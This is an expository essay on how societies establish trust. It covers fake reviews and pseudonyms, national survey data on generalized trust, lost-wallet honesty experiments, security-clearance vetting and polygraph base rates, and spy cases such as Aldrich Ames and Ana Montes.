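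After the fake review campaign ended, the share of one-star reviews rose substantially, especially for new products, and many of these complaints were about quality. This is evidence against some economists' suggestion that fake reviews could be harmless because the makers of good new products have the most to gain from being noticed. If those makers had been the ones using fake reviews, customers should have stayed happy.

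The law has since become stricter. Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned buying and selling fake reviews and allowed fines for businesses that knowingly break it. Britain banned fake reviews in April 2025 and required websites to take reasonable steps against them. Two months later, Amazon promised the British competition regulator that it would strengthen its checks and punish businesses that inflate their ratings. These measures came too late for He and colleagues to test. Fines deter only sellers whom the regulator can find, and a seller who can abandon his account and open another is hard to track down.

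### Why newcomers have to pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out what happens when anyone can change names freely. In their model, players meet at random, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, a few players leave and new ones replace them.

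When names are permanent, players can welcome newcomers and punish only known cheats. If players could change names freely, this policy would let a cheat take 2, return under a new name, be welcomed again and take another 2, while honest players earned 1.

To stop a player from cheating and then returning under a new name, veterans must treat newcomers badly. Suppose a newcomer has to cooperate in his first round while the veteran he meets cheats him, so he loses 1. A veteran who cheats another veteran gets 2 instead of 1, a gain of 1. If he then returns under a new name, he loses 1 in a round that would have earned him 1, so he is 2 worse off. He therefore does better to stay honest, as long as most players are veterans and he has at least an even chance of still playing in the next round.

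This hurts honest newcomers, who lose more than the veterans gain, because a meeting between the two produces a total of 1 instead of 2. Players could avoid the waste by threatening to stop cooperating if anyone cheats, but then one malicious player, or one who pressed the wrong key, would end cooperation for everybody. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large group where a few people make mistakes or cause trouble, no stable pattern of behaviour produces much more cooperation than making newcomers accept this initial loss.

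The lower prices that Swanson received under his new names look like dues of this kind. The theory may also explain a result that surprised Resnick and colleagues. In a smaller test with 35 pairs of lots, one or two negative ratings didn't change what buyers would pay a new seller. If a seller with a short, bad record can register again under a new name, that record can't hurt him much more than having none.

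Suspicion also does harm outside commerce. Friedman and Resnick describe an online support group for parents of premature babies where a girl deceived members for months with an invented story. Afterwards, members asked people to prove that they were parents of premature babies, and the atmosphere of suspicion discouraged some newcomers.

A website could instead charge an entry fee to make new names expensive, but the fee would keep out people who would gain only a little from joining. Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person a single pseudonym per community, issued by someone who guarantees that nobody gets two. Members could then stay anonymous but couldn't escape a bad reputation by taking a new name.

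### Advisers who find another job

American financial advisers can't shed their names so easily. They register with regulators, and anyone can look up their disciplinary history online for free. Kowaleski and colleagues used these records in their study of advisers' ethics exams. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) used them to find out what happens to advisers who break the rules.

About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those had more than one offence. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again, so the records were a useful warning. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, so about 72 of every 100 offenders either kept their jobs or soon found new ones in the industry.

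The firms that hired offenders tended to have more misconduct among their existing staff, and they paid less. Misconduct therefore hurt offenders' careers, though often not enough to drive them out of the industry. Misconduct was also more common in counties with many elderly and less educated residents. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms serve clients who don't know how to check an adviser, which would let those firms hire offenders without losing much business.

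A firm has less reason to turn away a dishonest adviser than a Maghribi merchant had to turn away a known cheat, because the firm mostly risks its clients' savings, while the merchant risked his own goods.

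## Why do some societies trust strangers more than others?

Reputation doesn't help with people whose record nobody can look up. A traveller who asks a stranger at a railway station to watch her suitcase relies on a general belief about the people around her. This belief, called generalized trust, varies widely between countries. In the 2017–2022 round of the World Values Survey, 72% of Norwegians, 64% of Chinese, 63% of Swedes and 46% of Britons said that most people can be trusted, according to *UK public among most trusting in world*, by the Policy Institute at King's College London. The figure was about 26% in France and Italy and as low as 5% in Colombia and Peru, according to Our World in Data's *When asked if most people can be trusted, responses vary significantly*.

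Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don't around the world* (2025) covers 25 countries. In Sweden, 83% of adults said most people can be trusted, compared with 14% in Turkey. The median was 59% in high-income countries and 27% in middle-income ones.

Sweden's two figures differ partly because the survey questions are worded differently. In the World Values Survey, people choose between saying that most people can be trusted and saying that they need to be "very careful" with them. In Pew's international survey, the alternative is that most people can't be trusted. Someone who thinks most strangers are decent but still locks her door could choose caution in the first survey and trust in the second. Among Americans, 34% chose trust when the alternative was being careful and 55% when it was distrust, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology*.

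*Americans' Trust in One Another* (Silver, Keeter and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on the older question wording, the share of Americans who said most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, and was still 34% in 2023–24. *The Long Retreat of Trust*, an unsigned data essay from Well-Being in America, puts the General Social Survey's 2024 figure at only 24.8%. But that survey relied mostly on face-to-face interviews until 2018 and moved largely online in 2021, so the latest drop may partly reflect the change of method.

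### Who are "most people"?

People's answers also depend on whom they picture when they hear "most people". *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* (Delhey, Newton and Welzel, 2011) estimates how wide a circle respondents have in mind, using World Values Survey questions about trust in particular groups. Some of these groups are close, such as family and neighbours, and others are distant, such as foreigners and people one meets for the first time. If people who trust foreigners are much more likely to say that most people can be trusted, but people who trust their neighbours are not, "most people" must mainly mean outsiders.

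Surveys often measure trust in strangers by asking whether "most people" can be trusted. Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011) found that in 41 of 51 countries, "most people" mainly meant people outside the respondents' own groups. But the circle of people respondents had in mind was wider in rich countries and much narrower in Confucian ones, and adjusting for this changed some countries' rankings dramatically. Welzel told the news site The Local that South Koreans had an especially narrow circle, followed by Thais and Chinese (Huggins 2011, *Survey*).

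China's 64% is therefore weaker evidence of trust in strangers than Sweden's 63%. When the interviewers asked about people met for the first time, 74% of Swedes, 68% of Norwegians and 52% of Britons said they trusted them. These were the three highest shares, so China, which ranked second on the standard question, must have ranked lower on this one.

Trusting people is also different from thinking well of them. In Pew Research Center's *Views of other people and views about political reform*, 88% of Indians rate the morals of people in their country as good, but only 38% say most people can be trusted. At least half of Indians therefore think well of others' morals without saying that most people can be trusted. In the United States, more people trust their fellow citizens (55%) than rate their morals as good (47%). One possible reason for the difference is that trust also depends on how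 much harm trusting the wrong person would do. A family with no savings has more to fear from one dishonest builder, even if it thinks most builders are honest.

### Seventeen thousand lost wallets

Surveys can't show whether trusting societies are right to be trusting. Alain Cohn and Michel Maréchal, who had tested bankers' honesty with coin tosses, wanted a measure they could use around the world. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), they and their colleagues had research assistants hand in 17,303 wallets at places such as banks, museums, post offices, hotels and police stations in 355 cities in 40 countries. The assistant told an employee at the counter that he had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it and left.

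Each wallet was a transparent card case that typically held a key, a shopping list and three business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held money worth $13.45, adjusted for local prices. The researchers recorded whether anyone emailed the owner within 100 days.

On average, employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. Money raised the rate in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. In those three countries, employees reported 46% of the wallets with no money, 61% of those with the smaller sum and 72% of those with $94.15.

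Only 29% of 279 leading academic economists and 18% of 299 members of the public correctly predicted that people would report wallets more often when they contained more money. On average, the economists predicted that Americans would report 69% of wallets with either no money or $13.45, and 66% of those with $94.15. Members of the public were further off, predicting a fall from 73% to 55%.

Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain the result, because security cameras and witnesses made no meaningful difference. Employees also weren't reporting wallets and keeping the cash, since more than 98% of the money was in the wallets the researchers collected. Leaving out the key lowered reporting by 9.2 percentage points. A key is valuable only to its owner, so employees evidently cared about the owner's loss. In a separate survey, people said that keeping a wallet with more money would feel more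 like stealing. An internalized norm against theft could therefore have been stronger when the wallet held more money.

Reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% across countries, and differences in national income explained only part of the gap. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, Switzerland and Norway had the highest rates, and China and Morocco had the lowest.

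Chinese researchers led by Qian Yang challenged their country's ranking in 2023. They repeated the experiment in China but also checked whether they could get the wallets back. Emails were about as rare as before, yet staff had kept most of the wallets safe. The original measure had grouped people who kept a wallet safe for its owner with those who stole it. Emailing a stranger takes initiative and depends on local habits, so email rates are a doubtful guide to which countries are most honest. The evidence for the effect of money is stronger, because it comes from comparing wallets within the same country.

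The employees may also have behaved unusually well. Ethics Unwrapped suggests they could have been copying the apparent honesty of the person who handed the wallet in. They were also at work, where looking after lost property may be part of the job. Scientific American notes that the study can't show what passers-by do with wallets they find on the street.

In a later paper, Tannenbaum and the same colleagues found that reporting rates correlated strongly with survey measures, especially generalized trust. China is a conspicuous exception, but people generally seem to trust strangers more where strangers behave better. This leaves open why strangers behave better in some societies than in others.

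### Do honest officials create trust?

The political scientist Bo Rothstein thinks people learn what to expect from strangers by dealing with officials. Suppose a nurse demands a bribe before treating a woman's son. The mother may conclude that if even a nurse is dishonest, other people probably are too. She may also suspect that everyone else in the waiting room has paid. And if she pays, she knows she too will break the rules when she has to, so she has little reason to expect better of others.

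Rothstein and Daniel Eek tested the idea in 2009 by asking students in Sweden and Romania to imagine needing help from an official in an unfamiliar country. Students who read that the official took a bribe had less trust in him and in people in that country generally. Because this was an experiment, we can tell that the story lowered their trust, but the students were only judging an imaginary place.

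Countries with little corruption tend to have high trust, but trust could be causing good government. People who expect others to pay their taxes may be more willing to pay their own, which gives the state money to pay its officials properly. To find out which comes first, Kim Sønderskov and Peter Dinesen followed the same Danes over time. Gaining confidence in public institutions predicted later trust in other people, but there was little sign that gaining trust in other people predicted later confidence in institutions. Danes rarely meet corrupt officials, so this is limited evidence about countries where many people do.

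Confidence in institutions can also change without a matching change in trust between people. The summary of a paper in the World Values Survey's *WVS Webinar on April 08. Trust in a Changing World* (2026) reports a sharp worldwide fall in institutional trust but mixed changes in trust between people. Rothstein could answer that his theory concerns police officers, judges and nurses more than parliaments.

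Migrants provide a better test because they change governments but keep their upbringing. Dinesen found that people from low-trust countries who had moved to northern Europe were more trusting than similar people who had stayed at home. In 2016 John Helliwell and colleagues used surveys from more than 130 countries to show that migrants' trust mainly reflected conditions where they now lived. Their country of origin had about a third as much influence. Yann Algan and Pierre Cahuc had shown in 2010 that some of this influence reaches later generations, since Americans' trust was related to trust in the countries their ancestors had left.

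Age at migration seems to matter too. Andreas Bergh and Richard Öhrvall found that among Swedes who had moved abroad before about age 30, those living in more corrupt countries tended to be less trusting. They did not find this pattern among Swedes who had left later.

Migrants aren't a random sample, and people willing to start again among strangers may already be unusually trusting. Moving also changes much more than the officials they deal with. A Turkish engineer in Copenhagen has new neighbours, a new income and safer streets as well as honest police. These studies are good evidence that trust responds to a person's surroundings, but they don't show that the officials cause the change.

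### The slave trades and mistrust in Africa

Trust could also depend on events that ended long before anyone now alive was born. For more than 400 years, slave traders shipped people out of Africa, and captives increasingly came from kidnapping and betrayal as well as war. In the 1840s, a missionary asked 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone how they had become slaves. Kidnappers had taken about 40% of them, and relatives or friends had sold nearly 20%.

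Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, suggest that suspicion was a useful rule during the slave trade and that parents passed it on. They combined a 2005 survey of about 20,000 people in 17 African countries with estimates of how many people slave traders had taken from each respondent's ethnic group, relative to the size of the group's land. People from heavily raided groups trusted relatives, neighbours, local councils and members of other groups less. An increase of one standard deviation in a group's exposure was associated with trust that was 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations lower.

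Cause could run the other way if groups whose members already distrusted one another sold more of their own people into slavery. To deal with this, Nunn and Wantchekon looked only at the differences in exposure to the slave trades that distance from the coast could predict, since groups near the sea lost more people. A group's distance from the sea doesn't depend on how trusting it was, and sub-Saharan Africans had no overseas commerce before the slave trades that might have affected trust in some other way. The result was much the same.

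The method fails if living near the coast affected trust in some other way, such as through closer contact with colonial rulers. The researchers allowed for several of these possibilities and also checked Asia and Europe, where distance from the coast had no significant relationship with trust. This is about as convincing as evidence on such distant causes gets, though it can't rule out every other influence particular to Africa's coast.

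People in raided areas might distrust others simply because weak courts there let cheats go unpunished. To distinguish this from inherited suspicion, Nunn and Wantchekon compared the history of a person's ethnic group with that of the place where the person now lived. People who move keep their beliefs but no longer live under the same local courts. Both histories affected trust, but the group's had at least twice the effect.

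Even so, by the researchers' figures, the slave trades account for only around 1% of the variation in people's trust in their neighbours, so they explain little about any one person's trust.

### Equality and diversity

In a 2005 article, Rothstein and Eric Uslaner argued that trust depends on equality. When rich and poor lead separate lives, they have little reason to think they share interests or values. Benefits for the poor alone can make this worse, because officials must investigate who deserves them and taxpayers suspect cheating, problems that benefits for everyone avoid.

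More equal countries tend to be more trusting, but comparisons between countries can't establish the cause. Rothstein and Uslaner themselves describe a trap in which distrustful people won't pay for universal benefits, so inequality and distrust persist. Bergh and Christian Bjørnskov argue that trust came first, and that high-trust societies could build large welfare states because their citizens didn't expect strangers to abuse the system.

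Using a survey of about 30,000 Americans, Robert Putnam reported in 2007 that people in ethnically diverse places trusted their neighbours less, including neighbours of their own race. He said they seemed to "hunker down".

Critics replied that the pattern may reflect who lives in diverse places. Silver and colleagues found that 40% of White Americans and 21% of Black Americans say most people can be trusted, and cited research linking experiences of discrimination with distrust. If those rates applied everywhere, about 38% of people in a neighbourhood that was 90% White and 10% Black would say most people can be trusted, compared with about 31% in one that was half White and half Black, even if nobody's trust depended on their neighbours' race.

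In 2020, Dinesen, Schaeffer and Sønderskov pooled 1,001 estimates of the relationship between diversity and trust from 87 studies. Greater diversity went with slightly lower trust on average, and allowing for other differences between people and places generally made little difference to this result. The relationship was stronger for trust in neighbours than for trust in people generally. The evidence is still mostly correlational. Trusting people might be more willing or able to move to certain neighbourhoods, and distrustful people may notice more differences between themselves and others.

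Neither theory in its simple form fully explains the recent changes in trust in Britain. Trust fell from 43% in 1981 to 29% in 1999, which is consistent with the sharp rise in inequality during the 1980s. But it recovered to 46% by 2022, although inequality stayed high and the White share of the population of England and Wales fell from 91% to 82% between the 2001 and 2021 censuses. Equality and diversity may both affect trust, but something else must have affected it more in Britain.

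### How quickly trust changes

American trust has fallen largely because older, more trusting generations have died and less trusting ones have replaced them. Individuals' trust changes less. When Pew asked the same 4,451 Americans about trust in 2020 and 2025, 73% gave the same answer both times, while 14% gained trust and 11% lost it.

Trust sometimes changes faster. Danish trust rose from 47% in 1979 to 79% in 2009. Among Britons born before 1945, the share who trusted most people rose from 39% in 2018 to 56% in 2022, which the arrival of new generations can't explain. But the 2022 survey included online interviews, which may have affected the answers, and people who live into their late seventies and beyond may be healthier and more trusting than those who don't. In Switzerland, trust has risen among people over 65 since the early 2000s and stagnated among the young, according to the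 LIVES Centre's *Social trust in Switzerland* (2026).

It is hard to show that a policy raised trust, because governments rarely reform their courts or welfare systems in randomly chosen regions, and a rise in trust after a reform could have many causes. Smaller programs are easier to test. In Sierra Leone, Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel studied one that gave randomly chosen villages money for local projects and help running them democratically. The villages got better public facilities, but the researchers found no significant improvement in trust.

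In a more encouraging experiment in Norway, Henning Finseraas and colleagues found that soldiers randomly assigned to share a room with someone from an ethnic minority later trusted immigrants more in a trust game. The experiment measured trust in one group soon after the soldiers had lived with one of its members, so the effect may not extend to strangers in general.

Making officials impartial is probably the most promising way to raise trust in strangers, but the evidence comes from studies of migrants, panel surveys and questions about imaginary bribes, not from a tested reform. If the Swedes Bergh and Öhrvall studied are typical, success would raise trust mainly among the young.

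## Can vetting find the trustworthy, and why do vetted insiders spy?

An intelligence agency needs to know whether a particular applicant can be trusted, not just whether most people can, and a mistake may get people killed. It therefore vets applicants, first asking them about themselves and then checking whether their answers are true.

### How an American gets a security clearance

Nobody can apply for a clearance on her own account. Suppose a Navy contractor wants to hire an engineer for a job that involves secret radar designs. The contractor sponsors her, and the process then has three main steps:

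1. She fills in a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Lying on it is a crime.
2. Investigators compare her answers with police, credit and employment records. For a Top Secret clearance, they usually interview her and people who know her as well.
3. An official called an adjudicator reads the file and decides whether to grant the clearance.

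The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) provides vetting services for 95% of the federal government, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's personnel vetting clearance process still plagued by problems*.

The adjudicator follows 13 guidelines. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computers. Each guideline lists reasons for concern and facts that can reduce it. If the engineer owes $40,000 for a hospital bill and is paying it off, the debt counts against her much less than if she had run it up by gambling and hidden it. The adjudicator is supposed to consider the whole person, but must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security. An applicant who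 is refused can appeal.

These guidelines are plausible but hard to test. An agency never gives secrets to the people it turns down, so it can't find out how many of them would have betrayed it.

### From periodic to continuous checks

For decades, investigators reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and those with Secret clearances about every ten. In between, the government relied largely on employees to report their own problems and each other's. If a man with a Top Secret clearance went bankrupt a year after his last investigation, nobody might have checked his finances again for another four years.

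Under continuous vetting, computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records and alert officials when something new appears. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2025 that all national security personnel were enrolled, according to the council overseeing the reform. DCSA ended the old reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026, according to the government's *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)* (2026). Contractors' staff must still update their questionnaires every five years (Smith, *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors*, 2026).

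The rest of the reform is late. The government planned to have its new vetting computer system fully working in 2019 but now expects to finish it in 2027 or fiscal year 2028. A GAO official testified in February 2026 that more than four million people held clearances and that a Top Secret clearance took over 200 days, 80% longer than the government's goal (Subcommittee on Government Operations, *Hearing Wrap Up*).

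It's also unclear what happens to the alerts. Jamison (2026) reports in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that contractors have asked for data on this and DCSA is gathering more information about how officials manage and resolve alerts. Without such data, outsiders can't tell whether continuous vetting stops betrayals or mainly produces paperwork about problems such as unpaid bills.

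### Honesty tests for ordinary jobs

A supermarket can't spend 200 days investigating a cashier, and since 1988 American law has barred most private employers from giving applicants lie-detector tests. Many use written integrity tests instead. Some of these tests contain direct questions about theft, such as how many employees the applicant thinks steal and whether she has stolen herself. Others use personality questions to measure traits such as dependability. People admit to theft when answering the direct questions, perhaps because those who steal tend to think that everyone does.

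In 1993 Deniz Ones and colleagues combined 665 estimates of how well these tests worked and found a correlation of 0.41 between test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance, which is high for a cheap questionnaire. The tests also predicted disruptive behaviour at work, but they were better at predicting a broad mixture of absence, rule-breaking and theft than theft alone.

Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in 2012. They analysed 104 studies that met professional standards for validating tests and found a correlation of only 0.15 between test scores and job performance. The correlation was 0.27 in studies by the tests' publishers and 0.12 in studies by other researchers. The correlation with misconduct at work was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, but only 0.15 when researchers used employers' records.

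That difference matters to an employer. Suppose half of employees break the rules and half of applicants score low on the test. With a correlation of 0.42, 71% of low scorers and 29% of high scorers would break the rules. With a correlation of 0.15, the figures would be 57.5% and 42.5%. An employer who rejected every low scorer would then turn away many honest people and reduce rule-breaking only modestly.

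Ones and colleagues replied that the new analysis had left out relevant studies. Neither measure of misconduct is reliable. People who are willing to admit bad behaviour on the test are probably willing to admit it in a later survey, which makes the correlation with survey answers too high. Employers' records leave out unnoticed thefts, which probably makes the correlation with those records too low. Like other measures of character, the tests seem more useful against many small thefts than against a single large one.

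### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

The 1988 law exempts government, and several American agencies still use polygraphs to screen applicants and staff. A polygraph records physical responses such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. The examiner then uses the responses to judge whether the person is lying.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains why even a fairly accurate test does badly at finding spies. In its example, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies. The test catches 8 of them (80%) but wrongly flags 1,598 loyal employees (about 16%), so only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy.

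The trouble comes from the base rate, which is the share of a population that has the trait a test looks for. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of guilty people whom the test catches and *f* the share of innocent people it wrongly flags, then the probability that a flagged person is guilty is

*s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

With *s* = 0.8, *f* = 0.16 and *b* = 0.001, the answer is about 0.5%. If an equally good examiner uses the same machine on criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty (*b* = 0.5), the answer is 83%.

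An agency can set the test to be more lenient, but then it misses most of the spies.

| People tested | Setting | Guilty people caught | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies | Strict | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies | Lenient | 2 of 10 | 39 | 5% |
| 10,000 suspects, 5,000 of them guilty | Strict | 4,000 of 5,000 | 800 | 83% |

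The lenient test gives the right answer for more than 99.5% of employees, but an agency that passed everyone without testing them would be right 99.9% of the time.

Doctors face the same problem when they screen for rare diseases, but they can usually send patients who test positive for a second, more accurate test. No such test exists for spies. Repeating the polygraph on the 1,606 people who failed would in theory leave about 6 spies and 256 loyal employees. That assumes the errors are independent, but a loyal employee who fails because questions about treason make him nervous may well be nervous again.

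The real share of spies is probably far lower than one in 1,000. The National Research Council mentions one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. Even if there were ten times as many spies as were caught, nearly everyone who failed screening would still be innocent.

### What the polygraph is good for

The council's example assumed a more accurate polygraph test than the research supports. All 57 studies that the council used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. A suspect asked "Did you take the file home yesterday?" knows what the question means, but an employee asked "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may think of something he once told his wife. Two people with the same harmless memory can react quite differently. A spy can also learn to control some of the responses the machine records.

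The council concluded that the polygraph's accuracy was "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening in federal agencies." If agencies used it at all, a failed test should lead only to further investigation, not to dismissal.

Many intelligence officials, however, value the polygraph more than any other method of identifying spies when direct evidence is lacking, according to the National Academies, the council's parent body. Their main argument is that the test has useful effects even if the machine is inaccurate. The prospect of a test may deter employees from selling secrets and dishonest people from applying, and people who think the machine will expose them sometimes confess.

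The National Research Council accepted that polygraph testing probably has some value in deterring misconduct and prompting confessions. But the evidence for confessions is mostly anecdotal, and the council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested on a real polygraph than on a dummy machine they believe is real. Deterrence also depends on people expecting guilty employees to fail. Several agencies seemed to pass nearly everyone, which would weaken deterrence if staff found out.

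Agencies thus have a reason to exaggerate the polygraph's accuracy to their staff, but their own security officers may come to believe that a passed test proves loyalty and stop looking at other evidence. The Energy Department, whose laboratories the council had been asked to consider, narrowed its polygraph screening in 2006. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed ending the screening altogether as an option for Congress.

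### Who spies, and when do they start?

The best public data on American spies come from Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), which covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. Herbig used press reports, books and court papers. Most of the 209 had been convicted, though she included some who fled, died or made deals with prosecutors. Sixty-seven had begun since 1990.

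About 59% of these 67 people volunteered, and 68% were never paid. Coercion was the main motive for five people who began before 1980 and for nobody who began later. Known spies have rarely started because of blackmail, though vetting officials have traditionally worried that an embarrassing secret leaves a person open to it.

Money was still the only or main motive for 25 of the 67 (37%) and played some part for 37 (55%). Herbig's summary gives 28% because it counts money as a share of all 134 motives she recorded, and many people had several. People who were never paid may also have wanted money, since half of those who received nothing, across all 209 cases, were caught before they could hand anything over.

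Loyalty to another country or cause was the main motive for nearly as many people (24 of 67). Resentment, usually about a job, was the main motive for 10 and a contributing motive for another 10. Some wanted to please a friend or lover. Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old retired army officer working as a defence contractor in Hawaii, began an affair with a 27-year-old Chinese student, gave her classified information and changed her name to a man's on his disclosure forms.

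Vetting at entry misses many such cases because the motive doesn't exist yet. Half of the 67 were at least 40 when they began. Even if a person's honesty is fairly stable, the temptations he faces change. An investigator couldn't have used a clean record at 25, even an accurate one, to foresee a divorce, a missed promotion or an affair 15 years later.

Herbig's appendix on personal crises describes how this can happen. A problem builds up over months while the person thinks about spying and resists, and then some smaller event makes him act. Her example is someone barely coping with a costly divorce until another lawyer's bill arrives. Of the 209 people, 33% reportedly had trouble with debt before they began, 10% had marital problems, 10% had started an affair and 9% had separated or divorced. While they were spying, 21% showed wealth they couldn't explain.

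Treating these signs as a test would be a mistake. Herbig had no comparison group of loyal employees, many of whom also get divorced or fall into debt. If a third of spies and a tenth of loyal staff have serious debts, a search for debt among 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, would find about 3 spies and 999 loyal people. Continuous vetting can find a motive that arose after hiring, but it has the same base-rate problem as the polygraph.

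A debt alert can still be useful if officials treat it as a reason to help. Biometric Update notes that officials are supposed to work with the employee where they can. Someone who gets advice on paying his creditors has less need to sell secrets to a foreign buyer. People will hide their money problems if admitting to them means losing their clearances.

Herbig's findings call for caution for other reasons too. She could count only identified spies, and she had to infer their motives from public sources, often from what the spies said after their arrest, when they had reason to make themselves look better. The later cases include more leaks to the press and illegal exports, so some of the changes since the Cold War reflect what prosecutors chose to treat as espionage. In the recent group, 43% held no clearance when they began spying. Many spies without a clearance used an accomplice who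 had access, or drew on secrets they remembered from an old job.

### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and worked there for 23 years before he betrayed it, so his superiors had plenty of time to learn his faults. In 1976 he left a briefcase of classified material on a New York subway train. In Mexico City in the early 1980s he drank so heavily that his superiors recommended counselling. He also broke the agency's rules there by beginning an affair with Rosario Casas, a Colombian diplomat who was a paid CIA source. In 1983 the CIA nevertheless made him head of a counterintelligence branch that dealt with Soviet operations, which gave him access to the names of the agency's most valuable Soviet agents.

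By 1985 he was getting divorced. The settlement left him with debts and payments of around $46,000, and he wanted to marry Casas, who had expensive tastes. On 16 April he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered information for $50,000. He later said he had meant to do it only once and give the Soviets little of value.

In June he gave them the names of more than ten people secretly working for the CIA or FBI. By his own account, he did this partly to protect himself, because any of those people might have learned about him in Moscow and warned the Americans. The Soviet authorities executed at least ten of the agents he betrayed. Over the next nine years he received about $2.5 million.

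Many people saw signs that something was wrong:

- His job gave him a reason to meet a Soviet diplomat in Washington, but he stopped filing the required reports on the meetings. The FBI asked for them, and the CIA never made him produce them.
- From late 1985 the CIA knew that it was losing Soviet agents at an extraordinary rate. It put only a few people on the problem and considered other explanations, such as broken codes.
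- In 1989 Ames paid $540,000 in cash for a house, on a salary below $70,000. He later drove a Jaguar to work.
- A colleague who had known him when he was short of money reported his new wealth that November. An investigator found several large bank deposits, but then left for a training course and other work, and for months nobody took over.
- Ames said that the money came from his wife's rich family in Colombia. The CIA made a superficial inquiry there and accepted the story.

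He also passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, while he was spying. The examiners in 1991 didn't have the full details of his finances, so they couldn't question him properly about them. Passing made him look less suspicious, and the National Research Council later warned about this kind of false reassurance.

The case against him came together in 1992, when Sandy Grimes, a CIA officer, checked his bank records against his meetings with the Soviet diplomat and found that large deposits had followed the meetings, sometimes the next day. The FBI began a full investigation in 1993, searched his rubbish and his house, and arrested him in February 1994. He pleaded guilty and received a life sentence. His wife received about five years.

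Inquiries by the CIA's inspector general and the Senate intelligence committee criticized the agency for tolerating a man whose colleagues knew that he drank, broke rules and handled secrets carelessly. No single item proved that he was a spy, since many CIA officers drank and a few had married into wealthy families. Different offices held different pieces of the evidence, and for years nobody connected his deposits, his unreported meetings and the deaths of agents.

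The base-rate problem is much smaller by that stage. The CIA had to look for a spy only among the limited number of people who had known about the lost agents, rather than among all its employees, and a few dozen names are few enough for investigators to check each person's bank accounts.

Continuous vetting would probably have noticed Ames's deposits sooner. But the CIA received a warning about his money in 1989 and handled it badly, so it might have neglected an earlier warning too. Unexplained wealth also appears after a spy has sold secrets. Ames had given away the agents' names within two months of his first visit to the embassy, long before he bought the house.

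His colleagues might have said more, and sooner. In a 1994 opinion poll that Herbig cites, Americans were evenly split on whether to immediately report a coworker who broke security rules or first advise him to stop. In practice, people with clearances very rarely reported coworkers. In later research, people said they would report a colleague if the conduct was serious and clearly related to security. Taking classified papers home meets that standard better than drinking at lunch.

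### Ana Montes and Nathan Laatsch

Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when the US government hired her. Marta Velazquez, a fellow graduate student in Washington, recruited her for Cuban intelligence in 1984, when Montes was angry about American policy in Central America. The following March the two travelled to Cuba on false passports. Herbig reports that their training there included encrypted radio messages and practice polygraph tests.

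Later that year Montes joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and became its leading analyst on Cuba. She memorized documents at work and typed them up at home. The Cubans paid some of her expenses but no salary, so colleagues had no unexplained wealth to notice. She passed a polygraph in 1994. Two years later a coworker became suspicious and reported her, but a security officer interviewed her and dropped the matter. The FBI arrested her ten days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when officials feared that she might pass on American war plans. She pleaded guilty and received 25 years.

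Montes already had her motive when she was hired, and vetting still missed it. Most of the guidelines concern things that leave records or witnesses, such as debts, arrests and drinking, and she had no such problems. Her opinions were common among students, and she lied about the trip. Vetting works badly against a competent person who believes she is doing right, since she may look more dependable than her colleagues. Higher pay wouldn't have stopped her either.

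Nathan Laatsch had even less excuse for not knowing the rules, because he worked in the DIA's Insider Threat Division, which looks for employees who might betray the agency. He had joined the DIA as a civilian in 2019 and held a Top Secret clearance. In March 2025 the FBI learned that he had offered classified information to a friendly foreign government, which ClearanceJobs, citing the Washington Post, identifies as Germany. ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* (2026) reports that the email in which he made the offer criticized the Trump administration.

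An undercover FBI agent posed as the foreign government's representative. Gokmen (2026) reports that Laatsch transcribed classified information at his workstation and left a thumb drive in a park in northern Virginia for the agent to collect. Laatsch said he was interested in citizenship of the other country and didn't need "material compensation". In May he hid more material in his clothing, and the FBI arrested him on the 29th after another delivery. He pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026 and is due to be sentenced in January 2027.

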